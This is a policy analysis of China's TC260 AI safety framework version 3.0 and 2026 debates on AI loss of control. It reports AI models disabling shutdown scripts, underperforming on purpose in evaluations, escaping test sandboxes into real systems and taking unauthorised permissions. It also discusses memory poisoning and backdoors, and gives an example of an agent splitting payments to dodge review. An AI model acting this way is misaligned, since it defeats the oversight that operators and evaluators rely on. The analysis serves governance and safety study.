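The evidence about DeepMind became less clear on 29 November. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks after the October finding, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely for any help from AI. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because it included measurements.

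### Suspicion of commercial motives

Anthropic had filed to go public shortly before the June paper, and by September investors expected a valuation of many hundreds of billions of dollars. Warnings that a product may be too powerful can work as advertising. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Karpf mainly asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, a question that would remain even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

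The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a sharper objection in June, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. Howard does not want a slowdown, but he argued that a company that wants one and has the best model should stop using that model for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. Anthropic was doing the reverse. The June paper contains a partial answer, that a company that stops alone only changes who is in front. Howard's rule would avoid this if it applied to each new leader in turn, but every leading company would then have to accept it, and Anthropic says no such agreement exists yet.

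Amodei replies that Anthropic has put up with accusations of hype for years and has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily verify that. The resignations are harder to explain as marketing, since Coxon and Benton attacked the company that would have benefited. METR's criticism of the August report also counts against the charge of hype, because METR found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. None of this answers the worry about self-regulation, and the evidence missing from METR's assessment strengthens it.

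### The official response in China

President Xi called in July for AI to remain always under human control, eight weeks before Amodei's essay and four days before OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face breach, so he was not reacting to either. The Straits Times reports that in August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. TC260 released Framework 3.0 two days after the essay, but it usually releases the framework in that month, and two days would have been far too little time to write it.

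State Security Minister Chen Yixin raised a different danger on 13 September, writing in a government outlet that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Chen called for stronger AI security in all areas. An operator could deliberately use such a model to attack a Chinese power grid, so Chen's concern is as much about who controls American AI as about loss of control.

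The part of Amodei's essay that provoked Beijing was about China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

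The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, responded in an editorial that the essay was a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", and it did not deny that people could lose control of AI.

The Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI should serve all humanity and that stoking fear and confrontation would harm global AI governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) also names the Foreign Ministry, while Stan attributes a critical response to the commerce ministry.

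The newspaper's charge is partly right. Amodei wrote that the measures should slow China and widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A larger lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken, so wanting one does not make the concern about safety a pretext. But Beijing has little reason to join the third step of the plan, in which China would accept limits on its AI while remaining behind. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down. The governments made some progress on a narrower measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and in November Amodei praised the White House for its steps towards it.

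### Chinese scholars and engineers

The experts the Global Times interviewed mostly discussed Amodei's motives. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of the Global Times report, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said cheap Chinese open models threatened Anthropic's business and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect it. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back.

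Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a firm that looks like strategic infrastructure gains political weight and a higher valuation. But Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Other Chinese scientists had reached that view independently of Anthropic. Zheng Nanning had warned of losing control through recursive self-improvement in July 2025, almost a year before the June paper.

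The distrust was deeper among engineers. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, writes that Coxon's resignation frightened many Americans, while people in China viewed it sceptically. Zhang explains that Chinese analysts tend to infer American executives' motives from company accounts and opinion polls, and so underestimate how sincerely people like Amodei hold their beliefs. Chinese technologists had long thought of their American colleagues as partners, but were now concluding that these executives were motivated entirely by hostility to China.

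Zhang's main example is Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose blog post of 13 September spread widely. Liu wrote that Anthropic's permanent control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. Yet Liu's account of the technology is close to Clark's. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on its chips, and expects AI to do this work equally well within six months to a year. Liu continues the work because other companies would go ahead anyway, and Benton described the same trap at American laboratories.

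Liu proposes giving everyone the most advanced AI, cheaply and openly, which is the opposite of Amodei's remedy. That would reduce the concentration of power that Liu fears, but if a model turned out to be dangerous, nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

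## What Framework 3.0 says about the four dangers

Recursive self-improvement, the main subject of Anthropic's warnings in 2026, appears on the first page of version 3.0. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It adds that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what they can foresee and control. Neither earlier version mentioned this danger. Each covered the other three in a single sentence, and TC260 now treats at least one of them, resource acquisition, in much more detail.

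### The self-accelerating trend

TC260 claims that the acceleration has begun and asks whether people will be able to keep up with it. English readers can easily miss the claim. The Korea Times' summary of Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says that AI "may show" such a trend, but the Chinese phrase, *yi xianxian chu* (已显现出), means that the trend has already become visible.

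The preface contains no figures to support this. In September 2026 the best public evidence was Anthropic's June paper, which reported large gains from letting Claude write code and run experiments, but also said that Claude was not yet building its own successors. In October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work, and in November METR published an estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. TC260's claim therefore went further than the measurements available at the time, and the later ones support it only for Anthropic.

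The claim is easier to defend if it is read loosely. "Learning and optimising by themselves" could describe any model that improves by practising on tasks a computer can mark. Recursive self-improvement, *ziwo digui tisheng* (自我递归提升), also requires each improvement to help produce the next. A chess program that plays a million games against itself gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs. TC260 puts both ideas in one phrase and does not say how much of the trend each accounts for.

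The preface also mentions speed and direction, which are separate problems. If models improve so quickly that engineers have two weeks to test a successor instead of six months, a slower schedule would help. It would help less if each model passed a hidden fault on to the next, as Clark feared, because the engineers would also need tests that could find the fault.

In chapter 2, TC260 gives each risk a number and a letter, and in chapter 3 it sets out countermeasures for each class of risk. The warning in the preface has no number. The closest entry to it among the inherent risks is section 2.1.3(g), on synthetic data, or AI-generated training material. TC260 warns there that a model trained on poorly checked synthetic data may drift from the real world, lose rare cases and amplify earlier errors, until its performance declines.

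For example, suppose 1 per cent of patient records concern a rare disease, and each model writes its successor's training records but includes the disease only 80 per cent as often as its own training records did. After five generations the share has fallen to about 0.33 per cent, and the newest model has hardly learned to recognise the disease. This entry describes AI making its successors worse, whereas the preface describes AI improving them. Either can happen, depending on how well someone checks the training material. A model could also get better at the tasks its developers measure while getting worse at others.

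### Taking what a task requires

Framework 3.0 covers resource acquisition in section 2.1.1(d), among the safety risks of models themselves, under the heading *xingwei pianli yuqi* (行为偏离预期), "behaviour departs from expectations". TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. The model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safety protections. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

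The sentence in the earlier versions did not explain why an AI system would do such things. TC260 now says that a model would do them because it is trying to finish its work. This is a short version of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and it does not depend on the system being self-aware or hostile. It also fits the cases from 2026, such as Mythos 5's search for cryptocurrency during an exercise.

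The words "without authorisation" are useful too. In version 1.0, TC260 warned only of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources", which could describe ordinary software that rents an extra server when a website gets busy. Under the new wording, a hospital could list what its scheduling agent may use and compare that with what it does use. If the agent reads the payroll database without permission to find out who is on holiday, that is the behaviour described in section 2.1.1(d), even if the resulting schedule is good.

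The entry is less exact about refusing instructions, because it does not separate dangerous refusals from intended ones. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a nerve agent, and TC260 itself wants models to have reliable safety mechanisms. Refusal is dangerous when a model keeps going after its user has told it to stop. The examples in the box below the entry make clear that TC260 had this kind in mind.

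Section 2.2.1(a), on agents, also covers unauthorised access, but there TC260 blames poor management of identities and permissions. Someone might steal an agent's login details or impersonate the agent, or a company might give it more access than it needs. This section would cover an accounting agent that can open every file because an administrator gave it the master password. If the agent had an account with limited access and went looking for the master password itself, the case would fall under section 2.1.1(d).

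The UN panel had considered the same two causes, poor security and faulty training, after the Hugging Face breach. TC260 lists both. The cause affects who can fix the problem. A company that uses an agent can correct its permissions in an afternoon, but only someone able to retrain the model can change its tendency to seek more permissions.

TC260 also suggests why that tendency might survive training. In section 2.1.1(b), it writes that without enough safety alignment (the part of training meant to make a model behave as intended), a model may not really internalise the rules. It adds that the makers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, and that outsiders have trouble auditing them. With open models, it says, users can remove or weaken the mechanisms, and nobody can update or repair every copy.

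### The cases in Box 1

Directly below section 2.1.1(d), TC260 placed a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour". It contains three kinds of case, which TC260 attributes to "industry reports":

- After a user told some models to shut down a service, they refused to stop. They changed or disabled the shutdown script, the small program that would have ended their work, and carried on with the task.
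- Some models noticed that they were in an evaluation. They deliberately performed worse, or concealed things they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- To raise their test scores, models used weaknesses or configuration mistakes in the test environment to break out of it and intrude into real systems outside.

In the second case, a low score can help a model avoid safeguards, because some tests measure dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that could complete 80 per cent but stops at 40 would avoid them. The capability thresholds of Western laboratories depend on models not doing this.

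TC260 does not name a company, a model or a study. The third case fits the Hugging Face breach, and the mention of configuration mistakes also fits Anthropic's incidents. TC260 does not mention that OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, or say how often any of the behaviour occurred. It writes that "individual models" refused shutdown or performed worse on purpose, so it is not claiming that AI systems generally do this.

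Such details could change how worrying the shutdown case is. A model might have been told to finish ten problems whatever happened, and then to stop after the seventh. If it disabled the script, it obeyed the first order and broke the second. That is a serious product fault, but it may be little evidence that the model was trying to stay on. It would be more disturbing if a model disabled the script after its user had explicitly told it that shutdown took priority. The description in Box 1 fits both cases.

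At the end of the box, TC260 concludes that as models become more autonomous, such behaviour could make safety constraints fail, let models evade human intervention and lead them to abuse their permissions. That would make it harder to control a system's actions, to interrupt it while it is working and to trust the results of safety tests. The first two difficulties come close to the usual definition of loss of control, and the third affects whether people would find out in time. TC260 calls these "new challenges" rather than a loss of control that has already occurred.

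### Attacks that nobody ordered

In section 2.2.3, on AI's effects on cybersecurity, TC260 separates intentional attacks from ones the user did not want. Section 2.2.3(a) covers criminals and other attackers who can now describe an attack in ordinary language and let AI carry it out. Section 2.2.3(c) covers an agent that has a legitimate task but oversteps the rules, "spontaneously" forms the intention to attack, and breaks into an information system by itself. TC260 says a severe case could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

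For example, a company might ask an agent to collect prices from every supplier in its industry by Friday. One supplier shows prices only to registered customers, so the agent exploits a flaw in the supplier's website and copies the customer database. Security teams often look for signs that an attacker is preparing, such as stolen passwords offered for sale. They would find none here, because nobody had planned an attack before the agent reached the login page.

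TC260 uses the word "intention" (*yitu*, 意图), which goes further than some Chinese experts would. Hu Naying had said that the incidents earlier in the year did not show that AI has a will of its own. But TC260 need not mean that AI has an inner life. The word can distinguish an attack that an agent plans in several steps from one that it causes by accident, such as by sending so many requests that a website collapses.

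Box 2 explains how such an attack becomes possible. Models have quickly become better at reasoning about code and planning over long periods, and people give agents access to networks, programs and files. If behavioural constraints, sandbox isolation and real-time monitoring are all too weak, faulty reasoning or a bypassed safeguard can lead directly to a real action. TC260 adds that advanced models have several times completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks during research and testing.

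This comes much closer to a threat model than the sentence in version 2.0. TC260 describes what the system can do, what access it has and which safeguards have to fail. Section 2.2.3(c) adds the reason for the attack, which is an ordinary task. Together, the two passages largely match Yoshua Bengio's three conditions for losing control. The main difference is that Bengio's system has a goal its developers did not intend, while in TC260's account the final goal can be exactly what the user asked for and only the method is wrong.

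One mistake can defeat more than one of the three safeguards TC260 lists. Mythos 5 argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitoring software that read its reasoning accepted the argument. If each safeguard stops nine dangerous actions in ten and they fail independently, only one action in a thousand gets through. But if a false belief like this disables both the model's own restraint and the monitor, only the sandbox is left, and one action in ten gets through.

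### Self-replication and power-seeking

Neither *ziwo fuzhi* (自我复制), "self-replication", nor *mouqiu waibu quanli* (谋求外部权力), "seeking external power", appears in the preface, chapter 1, section 2.1, or section 2.2 up to the first lines of Box 2. This account of version 3.0's wording covers only those parts, not section 2.3 on derivative risks (pages 12 to 14 of the Chinese text and 70 to 73 of the English). Version 2.0 put its sentence about both dangers under derivative risks, so TC260 may have kept the sentence in section 2.3, rewritten it or removed it.

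At the start of chapter 2, TC260 writes that AI "may even" break away from human control, and gives this as an example of a derivative risk. The framework therefore still includes some form of the extreme scenario, but it would be wrong to fill in the details from version 2.0. Readers could easily make this mistake because a Reuters report in The Straits Times, published on the day of the release, describes AI that copies itself and seeks power. That description refers to versions 1.0 and 2.0, and the report appeared about two hours before Xinhua posted the official announcement of version 3.0.

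Several earlier passages nevertheless cover parts of what METR calls rogue replication:

| Step | Nearest passage in version 3.0 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A model runs outside its developer's control | 2.1.4(a): thieves steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | A model that sends out its own files |
| It obtains computing power and access | 2.1.1(d): it takes permissions and resources without authorisation | Whether it can pay for servers and keep them |
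| It spreads | 2.2.3(a): attackers build and spread autonomous cyberweapons | Copies that a model makes on its own initiative |
| It survives attempts to remove it | 2.1.1(b): nobody can repair every copy of an open model; Box 1: models disable shutdown scripts | Copies that hide or move elsewhere |

A security team could use these passages to protect model files and limit an agent's access, both of which would make replication harder. The passages contain no advice to test whether a model can copy itself, as the Fudan researchers and AISI had done. They also cover the steps separately, although the danger comes from one system completing all of them in order.

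The shutdown case in Box 1 is the closest thing to evidence of power-seeking. A model that disables the script meant to stop it has kept some influence over its surroundings at its user's expense, though on a very small scale. Turner and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect this behavior under many different goals. Nothing in the case suggests that the model had a goal of influencing anyone after the task was finished.

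The Chinese terms help show the difference in scale. The permissions in section 2.1.1(d) are *quanxian* (权限), a technical word for what an account may do on a computer. The power in the earlier versions was *quanli*, the authority of officials and institutions. Permissions can lead to power, since an agent with administrator permissions in a hospital decides which doctors can open a patient's file and so has some authority over people. TC260 does not make this connection in section 2.1.1(d), but someone worried about power-seeking would probably start with it.

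### Human control and norms for catastrophic risks

The fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, is in section 1.5 and has the same name as in version 2.0. TC260's example of a "prominent risk" here is agents whose behaviour goes out of control. TC260 calls for international agreement on governance and for a system covering laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The principle ends with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times, which closely follows what President Xi told the World AI Conference in July.

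The choice of example gives some indication of TC260's priorities. According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing had explained the principle in version 2.0 by referring to runaway risks that could threaten human survival, whereas the example in version 3.0 is a problem that companies already have. The broad definition of *shikong* that Li Qiang proposed for Tsinghua CISS covers both. An agent that deletes the wrong records counts as *shikong* because it has missed its goal, but only a system that people can no longer oversee would make the aim stated at the end of the principle impossible to achieve.

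Human survival is still in the principles. In section 1.1, which is mostly about giving innovation room, TC260 calls for prompt measures against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security, and "human survival and development". This puts the extreme danger in a list with much more ordinary ones. TC260 does not say there how likely it is or whether it should take priority over the others.

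The strongest reference to extreme risks is in the introduction to chapter 1, where TC260 says it wants to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. This commits it to very little. TC260 does not define a catastrophic risk there, name the countries that should agree on the norms or set a date. It also begins the sentence by calling innovation the first priority, so the passage isn't evidence that TC260 supports a pause. Still, TC260 writes standards and has asked for common rules on catastrophic risks, and readers abroad can hold it to that request.

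In section 1.4, TC260 hints at where the work might happen. It wants to make full use of authoritative and open platforms, and its example is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promoted. In a commentary on version 2.0, Geopolitechs expected this organisation to represent China and its allies internationally, including at the United Nations, while the CAC concentrated on rules at home. If that is right, the organisation might produce norms that many countries accept without the agreement of the United States, where the companies behind most of the known incidents are based.

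Another entry shows how hard a wider agreement would be. In section 2.1.4(c), TC260 lists supply chains among the inherent risks and accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. Two days before the framework's release, Amodei had called for export controls on chips as part of his plan to make AI safer.

China's AI regulator also flagged risks of loss of control and risks involving AI and biology, according to a 10 September headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. TC260 released version 3.0 four days later.

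### From a possible future to reported behaviour

The table compares the sentence from version 2.0, in the English that Jiang quoted, with the passages on the same dangers in version 3.0.

| Danger | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0, up to Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Not mentioned; TC260 wrote of unexpected "leaps" in intelligence | Preface: a self-accelerating trend that is already visible |
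| Resource acquisition | "autonomously acquiring external resources", which "cannot be excluded" | 2.1.1(d): models may take permissions and resources to finish a task; Box 1: reported intrusions into real systems |
| Self-replication | "self-replicating" | Not named |
| Power-seeking | "seeking external power" | Not named; Box 1: reported refusals to shut down |

The largest change concerns resource acquisition. In 2025, TC260 placed it in a future in which AI had made a sudden leap, alongside self-awareness and a contest with humanity for control. A year later, TC260 describes it as something a model may do to complete an ordinary task, and does not mention self-awareness in the passages on model behaviour. It also cites reports of models that have broken into real systems, which makes the new entry harder to dismiss as science fiction.

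TC260 also moved resource acquisition from the third class to the first, where it sits next to false outputs and weak resistance to attacks. The framework introduces the three classes with different degrees of certainty: technical flaws in AI "unavoidably" exist, people may misuse AI or have accidents with it, and AI "may even" escape human control. Since section 1.3 calls for separate responsibilities for developers, service providers and users, the move makes resource acquisition mainly the developer's problem. In version 2.0 it was closer to a problem for humanity in general, which in practice can leave no one responsible.

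A drawback of the new position is that readers may think of unauthorised access as a normal flaw, like a chatbot's invented court case, and accept a certain rate of it. An invented court case is harmless if a lawyer checks it, but a model that hides what it has done may defeat the check. TC260 lists hiding and deception in the same entry as the rest.

The people who presented version 3.0 to the public emphasised broader changes. In a China Central Television interview that China Daily excerpted in English, Wen Yuheng said that listing the risks of agents and of embodied AI, such as robots and self-driving cars, marked a "structural shift" in governance, because what agents do in virtual space now affects the physical world. CCTV News stressed that TC260 had widened its view from single technical steps to the whole process, including data, applications and supply chains. Neither account singles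 out self-improvement or the refusal to shut down. Together they convey that agents need supervision, but they do not mention that TC260 had reported models evading it.

The scenario in version 2.0 began with an unexpected leap. Box 1 of version 3.0 instead describes a steady rise in autonomy, with early signs that developers can already study. A gradual rise suits a framework that TC260 revises once a year. But if the trend in the preface is real, the steps between one version and the next will keep getting larger, and a yearly revision may again come too late.

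## What the framework asks for and what has followed

TC260 wants companies to address the risks listed in version 3.0 at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement. Its recommendations are voluntary, so they cannot force a developer to stop training a model or keep one off the market. China has binding rules that can delay a launch, but most of them deal with harmful or misleading content, and one of the most important does not apply to models that stay inside a laboratory.

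The technical countermeasures take up about six pages of the Chinese text, with roughly two on inherent risks, three on application risks and one on derivative risks. The page or so on derivative risks covers AI escaping human control as well as AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. The discussion of version 3.0 below draws on its principles, its list of risks and the official explanations, and does not cover the detailed wording of chapters 3 to 5 or the appendices.

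### From training to emergencies

A developer has to train a model to stay within its limits even when breaking them would help it finish a task. In the commentary on overstepping that Xinhua published on 28 October, Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, argued that developers make this harder if they reward models for finishing tasks and pay too little attention to how they do so.

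Hu wants safety training to cover what models do as well as what they write, including when to stop. Suppose a reckless agent completes 95 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in ten of them, while a careful agent completes 88 and breaks none. A developer who counts only completed tasks will keep the reckless agent. If the developer deducts two points for each broken rule, the reckless agent scores 75 and the careful one scores 88.

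Developers also have to protect the training process. TC260 warns that attackers could poison the data, hijack a training run or plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that changes the model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears. A model with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test and still be controlled by an outsider who knows the trigger.

Testing should continue for as long as the system is in use. Li Yangchun, whose academy helped draft version 3.0, told CCTV News that testers should change the content, scope and setting of their tests as the technology develops, and run both regular and emergency tests. Li's scheme also relies on outside bodies to verify companies' own results, which requires enough competent testers. In June the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center published *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南* (2026), a guide for firms that want its first-level qualification in AI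 security services. It is unclear whether a qualified firm could catch a model that performs badly on purpose, as some models did in the cases TC260 cites.

A badly isolated test can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hu writes that putting "no internet access" in a prompt cannot replace isolating the network, and telling a model not to exceed its authority cannot replace controlling its permissions. The exercises behind Anthropic's four incidents failed in this way.

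Before deployment, the company that builds an application should match its safeguards to the risk. It may also be able to test the application in a regulatory sandbox, where errors are tolerated. That is sensible for a tutoring program that gets a sum wrong. But a mistake by an agent with access to outside systems could hurt people who never agreed to the trial, so a regulator would also need to limit the agent's access.

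According to section 2.2.1, a running agent can go wrong in its permissions, reasoning, tools or memory. For example, an attacker could plant a false note in a purchasing agent's memory saying that a supplier no longer needs approval. Weeks later, the agent would pay that supplier's fake invoices, even though its permissions and tools were in order. The operator would need good records to find the cause, and CCTV News lists traceability among the abilities that version 3.0 promotes. Hu adds that checking the agent's final answer is not enough, because abnormal behaviour can hide among large numbers of normal operations. Hu also wants companies to reassess a system after a major update, a new tool or an increase in its permissions.

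In an emergency, a company should be able to discover, locate and deal with the problem. Section 1.5 calls for a broader system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that industry bodies could pass incident reports on to users and security firms. This could have helped in the Australian case, where OpenAI contacted the authorities about three months after the breach.

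Hu gives more specific advice for emergencies. A person should confirm any operation that involves money, important data or production equipment, and the operator should be able to abort the task, revoke the agent's permissions and trace who was responsible. These steps work on machines that the operator controls, but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

None of these measures would halt development. The principles in version 3.0 set no level of ability at which a developer should stop training or withhold a model, and the official summaries do not mention one. Western laboratories' capability thresholds are supposed to set such a level. TC260 does call for prompt measures against risks to human survival, which a regulator might read as grounds for suspending a service.

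Releases can slow down without such a rule. Four days before version 3.0 came out, Concordia AI reported that the developer of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had released it in stages. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, a newsletter from a consultancy on Chinese policy, sees a "willingness to slow model releases" in China and expects the AI race to last a decade. A government planning for a race that long loses little if one model comes out a few months late.

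### Grading an agent that can make payments

TC260 grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matches the countermeasures to the grade. The list of factors in section 1.2 ends with *deng* (等), "and so on", so a regulator could add others, such as the extent of an agent's permissions. Version 2.0 used the same three factors and five grades, from low to extremely serious.

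The table compares two versions of a hypothetical payment agent. The first, used by a bank with 50 million customers, reads invoices, judges whether they are genuine and pays them. The second only drafts payments for fifty employees to approve. The grades use the scale from version 2.0 and are illustrative, not official.

| Factor | Agent that pays by itself | Agent that drafts payments |
|---|---|---|
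| Application scenario | High: it moves other people's money | Lower: an employee makes each payment |
| Level of intelligence | Fairly high: it judges documents and plans several steps | The same |
| Scale of use | High: millions of customers | Low: fifty employees |
| Likely grade | Major or extremely serious | Moderate or considerable |

The same model appears in both columns. The bank can lower the risk by changing what the agent is allowed to do, without waiting for better training methods.

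Section 1.2 does not specify how to combine the factors. Suppose a regulator scores each from 1 to 5 and gives the paying agent 5, 4 and 5. The average is about 4.7 and the highest score is 5, so the method hardly matters. A very capable research model used only by its developers might score 1 for scenario, 5 for intelligence and 1 for scale. Averaging these scores gives about 2.3, which suggests a fairly low grade, but using the highest score would put the model in the top grade. The choice of method could therefore decide whether the grading scheme covers the systems that Clark and Favaro worry about, which could build their own successors before anyone outside the company used them.

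Besides Version 3.0, the bank can consult a guide that CAICT and Xinhua's website published in June, which sets out safety levels for AI assistants from L1 to L5. The levels measure how well an assistant is protected, so L5 is the safest, whereas the highest grade in TC260's scheme marks the greatest danger. For financial services, the guide calls for a complete record of every transaction and mandatory human review of operations involving funds.

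If the agent makes 200,000 payments a day and each takes a person a minute to check, the bank needs more than 400 people working eight-hour days to review them all. It might therefore review only payments above, say, 10,000 yuan. An agent with an urgent invoice for 48,000 yuan could then avoid review and finish on time by splitting it into five payments of 9,600 yuan. TC260 describes this kind of rule-breaking in section 2.1.1(d), and the bank would notice it only if it also looked for patterns across payments.

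### The May guidelines on agents

More specific guidance on agents already existed when version 3.0 came out. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China had systematically treated agents as a separate subject of governance, rather than as one more use of language models.

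According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, a request TC260 had already made in version 2.0.

AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reports that the guidelines divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. At the bank, the decision to close a customer's account might be reserved for the user, paying a new supplier might need authorisation, and the agent might sort invoices on its own. The site also reports that agents in healthcare, finance, transport and public safety must go through official filing and testing before deployment, and that their providers must be able to recall them.

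These would be the document's strictest demands on agents, but AlgeriaTech's summary is weak evidence that they are binding law. Chinese "opinions" usually set goals for government departments and leave penalties to other rules. A bank would have to check what its own regulator requires.

The guidelines also promote agents. The Wire's *China's landmark framework for agentic AI and why it matters* describes a proposed "intelligent internet", in which agents would have digital identities, register their abilities and do business directly with one another. Registered identities would help investigators identify which agent took an action and suspend that agent. But the network would also make it easier for an agent to buy computing power or hire another agent, which would be a step towards resource acquisition if nobody had authorised it.

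### What the law requires

China has no general AI law. The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published an official draft by the summer of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers.

Scholars have written drafts of their own. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk AI activities. Licensing could let the regulator legally stop a dangerous project before it began, depending on which activities counted as high-risk. Another draft, from the China University of Political Science and Law, proposes closer governance of advanced systems and more complete rules on liability. Concordia AI's newsletter was still covering expert drafts in October.

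The existing rules apply mainly once the public can use a product. Under measures from 2023, some providers of generative AI must file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo a security assessment before launch. The measures exclude research and development that the public cannot access, although loss of control can begin there. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a laboratory could use AI to build better AI for years without launching anything. China's Cybersecurity Law would presumably apply if an agent broke into someone's computers, but only after the damage was done. In 2025 legislators added an article on AI to that law, which directs the state to strengthen risk prevention and supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies.

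Rules on ethics review, in force since March 2026, come closer to addressing loss of control. Most AI activities now need approval from an ethics committee inside the organisation. Highly autonomous AI for safety-critical settings may also need a review by outside experts. The Legal 500 lists the loss of human control over such applications as one of the concerns behind the rules. An internal committee is a modest safeguard when the organisation wants the project to go ahead, so the strength of the rules depends heavily on how often outside experts are involved.

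Outside assessment is mostly optional elsewhere. The Straits Times reports that under Chinese standards, developers may commission safety assessments from third parties, and independent researchers are expected to test and audit open models. A developer who commissions an assessment can usually choose the assessor and the questions. Li described spot checks by regulators as part of the new system, and these would reduce this problem if they were frequent enough.

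Version 3.0 also contains prohibitions on downloading and using open-source models. The interviewer raised them in the full television interview with Wen, reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), saying that the framework had drawn red lines. Wen did not list them, and gave a general rule that safety measures should become stricter as the risk rises. Because the framework is voluntary, the prohibitions carry no penalty of their own. They could still influence a Chinese company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator, but they are unlikely to influence a criminal abroad who has already downloaded the model. China then introduced new export controls on AI in October, and Concordia AI concluded that they did not mean "the end of open weight".

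### Abilities ahead of safeguards

Hu's commentary gives the most detailed diagnosis from a state research body since version 3.0 was released. Hu says the year's incidents do not prove a general loss of control but do show a gap between what AI can do and the safeguards that restrain it. Hu thinks the danger has not yet spread widely, so there is still time to move from reacting to incidents to preventing them.

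CAICT's tests support the claim about the gap. Its researchers found that a model may expand its range of actions on its own when something blocks its goal. When they tried to reproduce the reported incidents, some advanced models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu does not name the models or say how many attempts CAICT made, so the results cannot be compared with AISI's count of bad runs.

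Hu also acknowledges that although China has a base of safety assessments and standards, its methods still need work in testing during research, measuring dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring systems after deployment. These areas matter most for the four dangers. The missing tests that Wang Zhiwei complained about in September were closer to ordinary product security.

Concordia AI, which runs its own programme for monitoring advanced models, had come to a similar conclusion. It reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen several times over. CAICT has less reason to exaggerate than an organisation dedicated to AI safety, because it also has the job of supporting China's technology industry.

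In late 2025, the state-affiliated think tank report that Concordia AI summarised gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. The tone has changed since then. Hu does not rank the risk against others, but wants highly autonomous models to be independently tested before release. That would be a considerable burden to place on companies if officials saw the risk as remote.

### Can voluntary guidance change anything?

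A company in a hurry can ignore the framework. Careful testing takes time, and a rival that skips it may launch first. Officials have also focused their enforcement on other problems. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, targeting missing filings, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, unlabelled AI content and false information. A company could satisfy inspectors on most of these points without checking whether its agent would disable a shutdown script.

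It is also unclear how much the leadership wants companies to do on this subject. In ChinaTalk's May discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker said that the government had raised AI safety as something to think through but had not made up its mind. President Xi's speech in July was a stronger signal, but it created no duties for developers.

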